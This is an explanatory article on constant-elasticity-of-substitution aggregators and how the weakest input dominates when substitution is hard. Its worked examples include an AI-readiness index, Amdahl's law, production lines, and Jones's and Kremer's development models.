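# Bottleneck aggregation with CES functions: when value depends on the weakest enabling capability

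## What is a CES aggregator, and what does it say about enabling capabilities?

A constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) aggregator is a function that combines several scores or input quantities into one overall number. Economists mostly use it to describe how labour and capital (machines, buildings, equipment) combine to make output, and according to Baqaee and Farhi it is by far the most common form for that purpose in macroeconomic models. Writers on artificial intelligence also use it to study how much a firm, a laboratory or an economy gets out of a strong technology when something around that technology is weak. A single parameter sets how far strength in one input can make up for weakness in another.

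Suppose a manufacturer wants to use AI to forecast demand for its products. On a scale from 0 to 1, its software scores 0.9, and so does its planners' skill in working with forecasts. Its data quality scores only 0.3 because its sales records are patchy and sit in several old systems that do not match. Enabling dimensions are capabilities or inputs on which the value of something else depends. Here, the value of the forecasts depends on software, skill and data.

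The plain average of the firm's three readiness scores is 0.70. If a forecast can be no better than the records behind it, the firm's readiness is near 0.3. If the planners can repair the records by hand, the average may be about right. People who disagree about the firm's readiness may therefore agree on every score and differ only about how well one capability can make up for another. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) makes the same point about popular indices of how exposed jobs are to automation. Those indices add up the risk task by task with a linear formula, so they overstate job losses when the tasks in a job depend on one another.

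### The formula

The CES aggregator is

b = (Σ α_d e_d^(−ρ))^(−1/ρ)

where e_d is the score on dimension d and α_d is the weight of that dimension. The weights are positive and sum to one. The Greek letter ρ (rho) is the substitution parameter, and the larger it is, the more the weakest dimension counts. Barr (2026), in *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)*, uses the function in this form to estimate what AI could be worth to a company.

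The calculation raises each score to the power −ρ, takes the weighted average, and raises the result to the power −1/ρ. With ρ = 1 and equal weights, the manufacturer's scores become 1.11, 1.11 and 3.33. Their average is 1.85, and the reciprocal of that is 0.54. With ρ = 5, the transformed scores are 1.69, 1.69 and 411.5. The low data score now accounts for almost all of the average, which is 138.3, and raising that to the power −1/5 gives 0.37.

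Because ρ is hard to interpret directly, economists usually speak of the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1+ρ). This is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs used when their relative price changes by one percent. John Hicks introduced the concept in 1932 and Joan Robinson, independently, in 1933, according to HET Website's *The Elasticity of Substitution*. When σ is one half, a 10% rise in wages relative to the cost of machines leads firms to use about 5% more machines per worker. When σ is 2, they use about 20% more. "Constant" in the function's name means that σ stays the same whatever the mix of inputs.

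Scores have no market price, so in the manufacturer's case a rate of exchange replaces the relative price. This rate is how much extra skill would keep b unchanged if data quality fell slightly. Economists call the inputs gross complements when σ is below one and gross substitutes when it is above one. When inputs are gross complements, more of one can make up for less of the other only up to a point.

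### From the average to the minimum

Several familiar averages are the CES function at different values of ρ. The table shows each one for the manufacturer's scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, with equal weights.

| Substitution parameter ρ | Elasticity σ | Result | Overall score b |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | infinite | Arithmetic mean | 0.70 |
| approaching 0 | 1 | Geometric mean (Cobb–Douglas) | 0.62 |
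| 1 | 1/2 | Harmonic mean | 0.54 |
| 5 | 1/6 | (no common name) | 0.37 |
| approaching infinity | 0 | Minimum (Leontief limit) | 0.30 |

The formula is undefined at ρ = 0 because it would divide by zero, but its value approaches the geometric mean as ρ approaches zero. Economists call this case the Cobb–Douglas function, which is older than the CES function and widely used in production theory. In the Leontief limit, inputs are needed in fixed proportions, as in a recipe where extra flour is useless without more eggs.

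The overall score falls by more than half between the top row and the bottom one, though nothing about the firm has changed. The formula doesn't show that poor data hold a firm back that much. Anyone who picks ρ = 5, as Barr does, is assuming it, and that value has to be justified with evidence about firms.

The choice of ρ matters only when the scores are uneven. Because the weights sum to one, b lies between the lowest score and the highest, so a firm with 0.7 on all three dimensions gets 0.70 at every value of ρ. Small differences in the scores have little effect: scores of 0.70, 0.70 and 0.65 give 0.683 as a plain average and 0.681 at ρ = 5. The choice matters more for the manufacturer because its best scores are three times its worst.

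A firm's readiness also depends on which dimensions go into the sum. To draft letters with a general-purpose chatbot, our manufacturer needs software and skill but no sales records, so its readiness for that task is 0.9. Barr therefore calculates a separate readiness score, b, for each of seven sources of value, such as labour productivity or pricing, and includes only the dimensions on which that source depends.

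When ρ is above zero, the overall result falls toward zero as any capability's score approaches zero, and a score of exactly zero makes the formula divide by zero. Barr therefore sets a minimum score of 0.01, arguing that a capability scored at zero is economically the same as one scored barely above it.

The other is that the formula imposes one σ on every pair of dimensions. It treats software and skill as exactly as hard to exchange for each other as software and data, which few managers would believe. Hirofumi Uzawa showed in 1962 that there is little room to relax this while keeping the elasticities constant. The usual remedy is nesting, in which one CES function combines closely related dimensions and another combines the results. Barr suggests putting data and AI platforms in one group and organisational capacity and workforce in another, with a lower elasticity between the groups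 than within them. He considers this better founded in theory than his own single layer, but leaves it for later work.

### Where the function came from

The CES function reached a wide audience through "Capital-Labor Substitution and Economic Efficiency", a 1961 paper by Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow. Nerlove (1967), in *Recent Empirical Studies of the CES and Related Production Functions*, notes that Solow and Swan had each already used it in 1956, that one writer traced it to a 1954 paper by Dickinson, and that Brown and de Cani had a good claim to have derived it independently. *The Origins of the CES Production Function* (2020) treats this history as an example of multiple simultaneous discovery. Mathematicians had known the same expression even longer as the general mean of order p (here p = −ρ), and de La Grandville (2011) credits the classic treatment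 to Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya's book *Inequalities*.

Arrow and his co-authors wanted to know how easily manufacturers could replace labour with capital. They had census data from nineteen countries, collected in various years between 1950 and 1955, and the function gave them a simple way to use it. If doubling both inputs doubles output, and if firms pay workers what the last hour of work adds to output, then

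log(output per worker) = constant + σ × log(wage)

so the slope of a line through the data is an estimate of σ. Where labour is expensive, firms give each worker more machinery and output per worker rises, but it rises less if machinery is a poor replacement for hands. The method is fragile: Kmenta (1967), in *On Estimation of the CES Production Function*, points out that it no longer works once doubling the inputs may do something other than double the output. The cross-country estimates that Nerlove tabulates from the 1961 paper run from 0.72 for dairy products to 1.01 for nonferrous metals, and most are below one.

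Nerlove, drawing on the same paper, gives several reasons why economists cared about σ. It determines whether the growth paths in some models of the time are stable. It affects which goods countries trade, given how much capital and labour they have. It also determines how national income is divided between workers and owners of capital. If σ is below one and capital grows faster than the workforce, labour's share of income rises because labour has become the scarce input.

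Richard Nelson doubted that σ mattered much for growth. In 1965 he calculated its effect when capital grows 3 percentage points a year faster than labour, roughly the American experience between 1947 and 1960. With labour earning two thirds of income, cutting σ from one to one half lowers annual growth by only about 0.01 percentage points. Nerlove replied that the effect could be much larger over long periods, or where capital pulls far ahead of labour. Both were right, because the elasticity makes little difference until the inputs diverge. For the same reason, scores of 0.70, 0.70 and 0.65 give nearly the same result at any ρ.

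σ is harder to estimate for capability scores than for factories. Arrow and his co-authors combined quantities that people buy at known prices, and they used those prices to estimate σ. Data quality has no such price, so their regression cannot measure the elasticity between data quality and staff skill. An estimate for dairies or steel mills does not automatically apply to capabilities either.

### Two sign conventions

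Arrow and his co-authors put a minus sign in the exponent. Many later papers leave it out and write

b = (Σ α_d e_d^r)^(1/r)

with r no larger than one. This is the same function with r = −ρ, so σ = 1/(1−r). A harmonic mean is ρ = 1 in one convention and r = −1 in the other.

Many authors also call this second exponent ρ, which causes confusion. Putting Barr's ρ = 5 into the version without the minus sign gives the manufacturer an overall score of 0.83, which is above the plain average and close to the best score, the opposite of a bottleneck. Barr warns that 5 is outside the permitted range in that version.

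The exponent ρ in a CES function can be confused with the elasticity of substitution, σ, as in *Techno-Feudalism and the Rise of AGI* (2025). The paper combines human labour, AI labour and two kinds of capital in a CES function with a positive exponent ρ. It then describes ρ as the elasticity of substitution and concludes that human and AI labour are strict complements as ρ approaches zero. But as ρ approaches zero, σ approaches one and the function becomes Cobb–Douglas. Strict complementarity requires σ to approach zero, which happens when ρ goes to minus infinity.

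Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, avoid the problem by writing the exponent directly as (σ−1)/σ, which equals −ρ. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) uses the same expression with ε for the elasticity, but calls the exponent α, which other papers use for a weight. Its formula also divides each quantity by its weight ω before raising it to the power, so the factor in front of each term is ω^(1−α) instead of ω. The safest way to compare papers is to find the elasticity σ first, since it means the same thing in all of them, then calculate ρ = 1/σ − 1 and check the weights separately.

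The weights can change the answer as much as the sign. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) introduce their model of economic growth with an unweighted sum over tasks. With σ below one, this makes total output lower than the output of the smallest task. For the manufacturer's three scores at ρ = 1, an unweighted sum gives 0.18, which is below the worst score of 0.3, while weights that sum to one give 0.54. The results differ by a constant factor, here three, which is harmless in a study of growth rates. It would be a serious mistake in a readiness score, because the combined score should be on the same scale as the individual scores.

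### Two meanings of "value capture"

Barr calculates b to estimate the fraction of AI's potential value that a firm will realise, which he calls "capture". Suppose better forecasts would save the manufacturer $10 million a year if everything else were in place. Barr multiplies b by other factors, but if capture depended on b alone, the firm would save $3.7 million at ρ = 5, a capture of 37%. Using the plain average instead would give $7 million. The remaining $6.3 million of potential savings is never created, so nobody receives it.

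Business strategists instead use the same phrase to describe who ends up with the value that does exist. Brandenburger and Stuart's *Value-Based Business Strategy* defines a firm's added value as roughly the total value that the firm, its suppliers and its buyers create together, minus what the others could create without it. Under certain conditions, this is the most the firm can capture. *Value Creation Versus Value Capture* distinguishes how useful customers think a product is from what they pay for it, and attributes capture to the relative power of the parties.

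A score can therefore be low for reasons unrelated to bargaining, and a high score does not guarantee profit. If the software supplier raises its fee by $2 million, the forecasts still save $3.7 million and value capture in Barr's sense is still 37%, but the manufacturer keeps only $1.7 million. If the manufacturer repairs its records and raises data quality to 0.9, the saving rises to $9 million. But if its competitors do the same and cut their prices, most of that money may go to customers.

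## Why does the weakest dimension dominate when substitution is hard?

At ρ = 5, raising the manufacturer's data quality from 0.3 to 0.9 lifts its overall score from 0.37 to 0.90. If the firm instead leaves data quality at 0.3 and raises software and skill to the maximum of 1.0, the overall score rises by less than 0.001.

The weakest dimension dominates because the CES formula averages the transformed scores e_d^(−ρ), and this transformation widens gaps between low scores far more than gaps between high ones. At ρ = 5, scores of 0.9 and 0.8 end up 1.4 apart, while scores of 0.3 and 0.2 end up about 2,700 apart. *A new class of composite indicators* (Mariani, Ciommi and Recchioni, 2024) explains power means with negative exponents in the same way and notes that they emphasise improvements in low scores. Raising a strong score changes the average little, because its transformed value is already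 small and can only move closer to zero, while the large term from the weak score remains.

### The bottleneck share

To find how much each dimension matters, write the formula as b^(−ρ) = Σ α_d e_d^(−ρ) and differentiate both sides with respect to one score:

−ρ b^(−ρ−1) × ∂b/∂e_d = −ρ α_d e_d^(−ρ−1)

∂b/∂e_d = α_d (b/e_d)^(1+ρ)

The second line gives the rise in b per point of improvement in dimension d. Multiplying it by e_d/b turns points into percentages and gives the bottleneck share:

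s_d = α_d (b/e_d)^ρ = α_d e_d^(−ρ) / Σ α_k e_k^(−ρ)

The share of dimension d is the percentage rise in b when the score on d rises by one percent. The shares sum to one because raising every score by one percent raises b by one percent. *Weak Links, Good Shots and other Public Good Games* (Cornes and Hartley, 2006) uses the same slope and shares to study people who each contribute to something they all use. In a competitive market, the share is also the fraction of income that goes to input d.

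For the manufacturer, data quality's share is 33% under the geometric mean, 60% under the harmonic mean and 99% at ρ = 5. These shares describe the effects of small changes. At ρ = 5, improving data quality by 1% raises the overall score by 0.99%, while improving the software by 1% raises it by about 0.004%.

### A smooth version of the minimum

The exact minimum gives the lowest score a share of 100% and every other score a share of zero. When another score becomes the lowest, the whole share jumps to it. The CES shares move gradually instead. The ratio of two shares is

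s_i/s_j = (α_i/α_j)(e_j/e_i)^ρ

so when one score is a third of another, each extra unit of ρ triples the ratio. Software and data have equal shares at ρ = 0, and at ρ = 5 the share of data is 243 times as large. Readers who know machine learning may recognise the softmax function, which turns a list of numbers into positive shares that sum to one. The bottleneck shares are a softmax of the logarithms of the scores, multiplied by −ρ and adjusted for the weights.

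Computer scientists use functions of this kind because the exact minimum has a kink wherever two values tie, and many optimisation methods need a slope at every point. *Imbalanced Data Clustering using Equilibrium K-Means* (2024) lists three common replacements: LogSumExp, which is −(1/λ) ln Σ e^(−λx); the CES formula without weights; and a weighted average that gives smaller values more weight. Applying LogSumExp to the logarithms of the scores gives the logarithm of the unweighted CES formula. *Polylog-Competitive Algorithms for Dynamic Balanced Graph Partitioning for Ring Demands* (2023) proves that the slopes of LogSumExp with λ = 1 are never negative and sum to one, like the bottleneck shares.

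Economists who study public goods call the intermediate case a "weaker link". In *Introductions of Invasive Species*, Burnett (2006) models efforts to keep out invasive species and explains that contributions above the lowest one still help, but progressively less.

### What an extra tenth of a point is worth

A one percent improvement is only 0.003 points for the manufacturer's data and 0.009 points for its software. To compare equal numbers of points, divide the slope for one dimension by the slope for another. The overall score b cancels, leaving

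(α_i/α_j)(e_i/e_j)^(−(1+ρ))

With equal weights, a small improvement in data is therefore worth 3^(1+ρ) times the same improvement in software. The table also shows the effect of adding a full 0.1 to one score while holding the other two fixed.

| ρ | Share of data quality | Marginal value of data relative to software | Rise in b when data go from 0.3 to 0.4 | Rise in b when software goes from 0.9 to 1.0 |
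|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (arithmetic mean) | 14% | 1 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 33% | 3 | 0.063 | 0.022 |
| 1 (harmonic mean) | 60% | 9 | 0.095 | 0.011 |
| 5 | 99% | 729 | 0.122 | 0.0001 |
| infinity (minimum) | 100% | infinite | 0.100 | 0 |

The weights can offset this effect only when ρ is small. For an extra point of software to be worth as much as an extra point of data, software would need nine times the weight of data under the harmonic mean and 729 times the weight at ρ = 5.

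At ρ = 5, raising the firm's data score by 0.1 raises its overall score by 0.122, which is more than it would gain under the exact minimum. Because ρ is finite, strong software and skill keep the overall score above the data score, here about 1.24 times as high. That ratio stays roughly the same as the data score improves, as long as data remains by far the weakest dimension.

### How far above the minimum can the result lie?

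Call the lowest score m and its weight α, and let ρ be positive. Every score is at least m, so every transformed score is at most m^(−ρ), and so is their weighted average. Raising that average to the power −1/ρ reverses the inequality, which gives b ≥ m. For the upper bound, drop every term except the weakest one. All the terms are positive, so the sum is larger than α m^(−ρ), and b is smaller than α^(−1/ρ) m. Together:

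m ≤ b < α^(−1/ρ) m

Cornes and Hartley reach the upper bound by letting every contribution except the weakest go to infinity. Even then, the result cannot exceed a fixed multiple of the weakest contribution.

How tight this limit is depends on ρ and on the weight. With six equally weighted dimensions, the multiple is 1.43 at ρ = 5 but 6 for the harmonic mean. Suppose the manufacturer scores 0.9 on every dimension except data, which stays at 0.3. At ρ = 5 the result is 0.43, fairly close to the minimum. The harmonic mean is 0.675, more than twice the weakest score and much nearer the plain average of 0.80, and the share of data is only 37.5%. An elasticity below one is therefore not enough to make the weakest dimension decisive.

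With six equal weights, ρ has to be about 19, an elasticity of 0.05, to guarantee a result within 10% of the minimum. *Continuous Optimization of Adaptive Quadtree Structures* (2017) uses ρ = 16 in a smooth replacement for the minimum in a structural design problem.

Barr writes that at ρ = 5, a single score of 0.3 lowers the result by about 70% compared with a firm that has no bottleneck. If the other scores are 1.0, Barr's formula gives a smaller reduction of 63% with three equal weights, or 57% with six. The reduction would be 70% only if the result equaled the lowest score.

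The same bound can limit growth. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a CES function with equal weights on researchers' effort and computing power to calculate how much faster AI software could improve if effort grew without limit while computing power stayed fixed. The ceiling is 2^(1/ρ) times the present pace: twice as fast at ρ = 1, 4 times at ρ = 0.5 and 32 times at ρ = 0.2 (the paper uses the opposite sign for ρ). The two inputs are gross complements at all three values, but a ceiling of 32 times still allows a very large acceleration.

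### When the scores are nearly even

An approximation shows why ρ has little effect when the scores are nearly even. Let μ be the weighted mean of the scores and v their weighted variance, and write each score as μ(1 + x_d), where x_d is its proportional distance from the mean. For small x_d,

(1 + x_d)^(−ρ) ≈ 1 − ρ x_d + ½ρ(1+ρ) x_d²

The weighted average of x_d is zero, and that of x_d² is v/μ². The average of the transformed scores is therefore about μ^(−ρ) [1 + ½ρ(1+ρ) v/μ²], and raising it to the power −1/ρ gives

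b ≈ μ − ((1+ρ)/2) × v/μ

The overall score is thus roughly the mean minus a penalty for unevenness that grows with ρ. Scores of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 have a mean of 0.70 and a variance of 0.0067. At ρ = 5, the approximation gives 0.671 and the exact formula gives 0.672. Both results are more than twice as far from the minimum as from the mean.

A small increase in the 0.6 still raises the overall score 5.6 times as much as the same increase in the 0.8. A firm can therefore gain most, point for point, by improving its weakest capability even when its overall score is near its average.

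The approximation fails when scores are very uneven. At ρ = 10, it gives the original manufacturer 0.07, far below both the exact result of 0.33 and the manufacturer's lowest score of 0.3. The close match at ρ = 5 (0.36 against an exact 0.37) is a coincidence, since the error is larger at ρ = 1 (0.59 against an exact 0.54).

Income statistics show the same pattern. The Atkinson index measures inequality as the proportional shortfall of a power mean b below the plain average μ, or 1 − b/μ. *Measuring inequality and social stratification with Lorenz curvature* (2026) notes that the power mean has negative order whenever the index's parameter for aversion to inequality, which equals 1 + ρ, is above one. For one example distribution, *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* reports shortfalls of 16.2%, 31.7% and 42.7% at ρ = 0, 1 and 2. According to the approximation, the second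 and third shortfalls should be two and three times the first, but they are almost two and about 2.6 times as large. The shortfall cannot keep growing in proportion to 1 + ρ, because b never falls below the lowest income.

Italy's national statistics institute uses a well-being index of this form. Mazziotta and Pareto (2017), in *Measuring Well-Being Over Time*, define it as the mean minus the standard deviation times the coefficient of variation, which equals μ − v/μ, the approximation at ρ = 1. They first rescale the indicators to run from about 70 to 130, which makes most profiles look nearly even. Indicators of 130, 130 and 70 give an index of 102.7, compared with a mean of 110. On a scale from 0 to 1, the same indicators would be 1, 1 and 0, and their harmonic mean would be zero.

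Mazziotta and Pareto also ranked 30 countries by this index, by a geometric mean and by the minimum, with a different rescaling for each method. The rankings were very similar, with correlations between 0.945 and 0.962, but the United States came first by the geometric mean and ninth by the other two methods.

### Two weak dimensions

Suppose that the manufacturer's planners also have little skill in working with forecasts, so that software scores 0.9 and both skill and data score 0.3. At ρ = 5 the overall score is 0.33, only slightly below the 0.37 with one weak dimension, but it is much harder to raise. Raising data quality alone to 0.9 lifts the overall score by only 0.05, because skill still holds it down, while raising both lifts it by 0.57. So although data and skill each have a share of almost exactly 50%, fixing only one of them does not solve half the problem.

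The bottleneck share is therefore a poor guide to large projects. It is correct for the first percent of improvement, but it falls as the dimension improves. A firm that evaluates the two repairs separately could reject both, even if making both would be well worth the money.

With an exact minimum, improving only one of two tied dimensions gains nothing. Cornes and Hartley show that when different people control the inputs, a group can get stuck at any common contribution level up to the lowest one that any member would prefer, because nobody benefits from contributing more than the others. With a CES function and a finite positive ρ, there is only one equilibrium, because an extra contribution always helps a little. As ρ grows without limit, that equilibrium approaches one of the many possible under the exact minimum, though typically not the one best for everybody.

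When the weak scores differ, the second weakest gradually becomes the bottleneck as the weakest improves. In this example, software stays at 0.9 and skill at 0.5, with equal weights and ρ = 5.

| Data quality | Overall score b | Share of data | Share of skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.37 | 92% | 7% |
| 0.4 | 0.47 | 74% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 0.54 | 49% | 49% |
| 0.6 | 0.58 | 28% | 69% |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 5% | 90% |

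The first 0.1 improvement in data quality raises b by 0.10. The step from 0.5 to 0.6 adds only 0.04, and the last three steps together add about 0.03. Once data quality passes 0.5, the firm gains more per point by training its planners.

Unequal weights move this crossing point. A point of improvement is worth the same in dimensions i and j when

e_i/e_j = (α_i/α_j)^(1/(1+ρ))

The harder substitution is, the less the weights affect which dimension to improve next. If data have twice the weight of skill and skill stays at 0.5, improving data helps more than improving skill until data reach 0.71 under the harmonic mean, but only until they reach 0.56 at ρ = 5.

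### Weights that sum to one, and plain sums

The lower bound b ≥ m depends on the weights summing to one. Jones and Tonetti introduce their model with the unweighted form (Σ e_d^(−ρ))^(−1/ρ). When ρ is above zero, this falls below the lowest score, m, because the sum inside the parentheses contains the full term m^(−ρ) plus a positive term for every other dimension.

For n dimensions, the unweighted sum gives n^(−1/ρ) times the result with equal weights. With three dimensions, this factor is 0.80 at ρ = 5, 0.33 at ρ = 1 and about 0.00002 at ρ = 0.1. The unweighted version therefore shrinks to zero as ρ approaches zero, while the weighted version approaches the geometric mean.

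Adding a dimension also affects the two versions differently. Suppose the manufacturer adds a fourth dimension, cybersecurity, and scores 0.9 on it. Under the harmonic mean with equal weights, its overall score rises from 0.54 to 0.60, because equal weights pull the result toward the new score. Any new score above the current b therefore raises b. With a plain sum at ρ = 1, the overall score falls from 0.18 to 0.15, even though the new score is as good as the firm's best. Every dimension added to a plain sum lowers the overall score because it is one more thing that has to go right.

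Jones and Tonetti point out that adding tasks can easily reduce output when tasks are complements. Their model therefore keeps the set of tasks fixed and represents inventions as new procedures for old tasks. Farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and a plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. A firm uses whichever procedure is cheapest, so a new one cannot make it worse off.

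Jones and Tonetti also say the weakest task's output is a ceiling on total output, but in a footnote they limit this claim to a discrete number of tasks. In their full model, tasks lie on a continuous line of length one. If the weights on that line average one, the formula is again a weighted mean, so total output is at least the weakest task's output.

Which version is closer to the minimum depends on the scores. *Continuous Optimization of Adaptive Quadtree Structures* divides the sum by the number of terms and states that this reduces the approximation error. It does when the scores are equal. With 0.7 on all three dimensions and ρ = 5, the divided version gives exactly 0.70 and the plain sum gives 0.56. But the plain sum is much closer for the original manufacturer, which has one very low score. There the true minimum is 0.3, and the plain sum gives 0.2995 while the divided version gives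 0.37.

When weights sum to one, a firm can dilute a bottleneck by adding a stronger dimension. Adding cybersecurity raises the manufacturer's score under the harmonic mean, even though its sales records haven't improved. At ρ = 5, the same addition raises the score only from 0.37 to 0.39.

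## Which ways of working make the weakest part decisive?

The way people organise their work can determine ρ, or at least limit its range, before anyone collects data. Suppose a software team puts ten hours of work into each new feature, four on coding and six on review, testing and release. An AI tool then makes the coding ten times faster. The team's gain depends on whether its members do the stages in turn, work side by side as specialists, or move to wherever they are most useful.

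### When the times add up

Someone working alone used to finish a feature in 10 hours, 4 of which went to coding. Coding now takes 0.4 hours, so the feature takes 6.4 hours and the work goes 1.56 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the other 6 hours would remain, and the work would go only 1.67 times as fast.

In general, let α_d be the share of the original time that stage d took, and let e_d be its new speed as a multiple of the old one. The stage now takes α_d/e_d of the original total, so

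overall speed = 1 / Σ (α_d/e_d)

This is a weighted harmonic mean, the CES aggregator at ρ = 1 and σ = 1/2. When only one stage improves, computer scientists call the result Amdahl's law. Gene Amdahl, a computer architect, argued in 1967 that the part of a program that cannot run in parallel limits what extra processors can achieve. If a stage takes a share p of the time and becomes s times faster,

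speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

As s grows, this approaches 1/(1 − p). That limit is the earlier bound α^(−1/ρ) m with ρ = 1, where the weakest dimension is the unimproved 60% of the work.

At ρ = 1, a stage's bottleneck share is its share of the current total time, so you can measure it by timing each stage. Coding's share falls from 40% to 6%, so doubling its speed again would speed up the whole job by only 3%.

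How well the stages of a job substitute for each other depends on whether their scores measure hours saved or speed. An hour saved on coding is worth exactly as much as an hour saved on testing, so hours saved are perfect substitutes and call for a plain average. Speeds are gross complements, with an elasticity of one half, because doubling the speed of a stage saves less time the faster it already is. Scores that measure speed therefore need a harmonic mean.

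*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a robot that solders cables in electric motors. Soldering took up about half of one production stage, and the robot raises that stage's output per hour by 81% to 99%. But the stage accounts for only a tenth of the 3,197 seconds of work in each motor, so the estimated gain in total output is 4.7% to 5.2%. Eliminating the stage would raise total output by only 11%. These total-output figures come from adding up the times for one motor, and they would be wrong for a factory whose stages all run at once.

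### When stages run side by side

On an assembly line, each station works on a different item at the same moment. If station d can process c_d items an hour and every item has to pass through every station, the line's long-run output is

throughput = min(c_1, c_2, …, c_n)

A production line whose stations work in sequence corresponds to the Leontief limit of the CES function, where the elasticity of substitution σ is 0. Speeding up a station raises output only if that station is the slowest, and only until the next slowest station limits the line.

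The AI tool would therefore add nothing to the output of two specialists, one who codes and one who does the rest. The second specialist needs six hours per feature, so the pair completes a feature every six hours with or without the tool. With the tool, they finish each feature 6.4 hours after coding starts instead of 10. So the time to finish each feature follows the harmonic mean, while the number of features per month follows the minimum.

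Random delays can push output below even the slowest station's average. Suppose two stations on a line can each complete either 4 or 6 items in a given hour, independently and with equal probability, so each averages 5. With no room to store items between them, the line completes 6 only when both stations can, and it averages 4.5. A stock of half-finished items between the stations brings the average closer to 5.

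### When people can move to the slow task

Now suppose both team members can do either job. Before the tool arrives, they share 10 hours of work per feature and complete one every 5 hours. Afterwards, they share 6.4 hours and complete one every 3.2 hours. Their output rises by a factor of 1.56, even though every feature still needs coding and review in fixed proportions. The gain comes because the former coder now spends most of the day on review.

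This is true more generally. Let l_d be the labour that goes into task d and a_d the output of one unit of that labour, so the task's output is a_d l_d. Leaving out the weights for simplicity, the team wants to maximise

(Σ (a_d l_d)^(−ρ))^(−1/ρ), with Σ l_d = 1

At the maximum, a little more labour is worth the same on every task, so a_d^(−ρ) l_d^(−ρ−1) has to be equal across tasks. Solving for l_d shows that labour is proportional to a_d^(σ−1). When σ is below one this exponent is negative, so the least productive task gets the most labour. Substituting these amounts back into the formula gives

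maximum output = (Σ a_d^(σ−1))^(1/(σ−1))

The result is another CES function, with 1 − σ in place of ρ. For gross complements, 1 − σ is at most one. Even when the tasks cannot replace each other at all, a low productivity in one task reduces the combined productivity no more than it would in a harmonic mean.

To compare output before and after an improvement, let w_d be task d's initial share of labour, so that the weights sum to one, and let g_d be the factor by which its productivity rises. Output then rises by a factor of (Σ w_d g_d^(σ−1))^(1/(σ−1)). At σ = 0 this is Amdahl's law. The table shows the gain when coding starts with 40% of the labour and becomes ten times faster.

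| Elasticity between tasks σ | ρ | Gain if people stay put | Gain if people move | Ceiling with instant coding if people move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.51 | 2.51 | none |
| 1/2 | 1 | 1.56 | 1.89 | 2.78 |
| 1/6 | 5 | 1.11 | 1.65 | 1.85 |
| 0 | infinity | 1.00 | 1.56 | 1.67 |

At ρ = 5, the team gains 11% if everyone stays put and 65% if people move. Moving makes no difference at σ = 1, because the best division of labour then doesn't depend on productivity.

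Barr's ρ = 5 is therefore hard to justify for capabilities that draw on one pool of staff time or money that can be moved between them. If the manufacturer's scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 measured how productive such a pool is in each area, the effective parameter would be 5/6 instead of 5. The firm's overall score would then be 0.55, almost the same as the harmonic mean, instead of 0.37.

The calculation assumes that the second hour on a task achieves as much as the first. If the output of a task is instead a_d l_d^β, with β below one, the same steps give an effective parameter of ρ/(1 + βρ), which is always below 1/β. An effective value of 5 then requires β to be below 0.2, which means doubling the effort on a task raises its output by less than 15%. Some weaknesses respond this little to extra effort. For example, more staff can reconcile the manufacturer's mismatched sales records, but they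 cannot recreate sales that nobody recorded.

### Weak links between industries

Jones (2010; final version 2011) derives the same softening for a whole economy in *Intermediate Goods and Weak Links in the Theory of Economic Development*. Jones wanted to explain why income per person at the end of the twentieth century was more than 50 times as high in the United States as in Ethiopia or Tanzania. One possible reason is that firms need many things at once. A sock factory with good instructions still produces little if it cannot import knitting machines, get thread, keep the power on or find buyers.

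In the model, firms buy every good as an input to production, where goods are gross complements, and households buy it for consumption, where goods are gross substitutes. For example, banks can hardly do without computers, but someone looking for entertainment can watch television or ride a bike instead of playing a computer game.

How much a weak industry hurts depends on how the economy allocates its resources. Jones works through an extreme case in which inputs cannot replace each other, consumer goods are perfect substitutes, and inputs make up half the value of output. If every industry gets the same labour, capital and inputs, the economy's productivity is the arithmetic mean of the industries' productivities times their minimum. In a competitive market without distortions, it is their maximum times their harmonic mean. For three equally large groups of industries with productivities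 of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the economy's productivity is 0.21 with equal allocation and 0.49 in the competitive market.

The minimum becomes a harmonic mean because the market sends extra labour and capital to the weak industry, whose output every other industry needs. The arithmetic mean becomes a maximum because households buy only the good that is cheapest to produce. Two countries with identical technology could therefore have very different incomes if theft, taxes or regulation in one of them kept labour and capital from moving. For example, an unreliable electricity company that loses part of its revenue to corrupt officials has less reason to expand, even though expansion would help most there.

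Jones gives a second explanation that does not depend on weak links. Electricity helps to produce steel, and steel helps to build power stations, so a loss of productivity in one industry reduces output in others, which then reduces output in the first. If intermediate inputs make up half the value of output and capital has its usual share, doubling productivity everywhere raises output eightfold, compared with 2.8 times in a model without intermediate inputs. This multiplier would be just as large at σ = 1.

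The weak links mattered less than Jones had expected because substitution elsewhere in the economy offset them. A firm with a bad supplier may be able to import the part, and a household can buy a different product. So a low elasticity of substitution inside a production process does not imply an equally low one for the firm or the country.

### When every step has to succeed

Adding more workers does not always make up for bad ones. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, studied work in which a mistake at any step can ruin the product. The name comes from the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded because one kind of component, a set of seals called O-rings, failed in the cold. Kremer gives each worker a quality q, the fraction of the product's maximum value that survives on average when that worker does the task. With n tasks, and leaving out capital,

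output = n B × q_1 × q_2 × … × q_n

where B is output per worker if nobody makes a mistake. Small differences add up quickly. With ten tasks, the product of the qualities is 0.90 if every worker has a quality of 0.99, but only 0.60 if every worker has 0.95. A firm cannot fix this with more people, because two mediocre chefs do not replace one good one.

A product of scores has an elasticity of substitution of exactly one, because it is the geometric mean raised to the power n. This theory is therefore not a case of CES with σ below one, though people often cite it as an example of a bottleneck. For the manufacturer's three scores, the product is 0.243. Raising the data score by 10%, from 0.3 to 0.33, raises the product by 10%, and so does raising the software score by 10%, from 0.9 to 0.99. If σ were below one, the improvement in data would have the larger effect.

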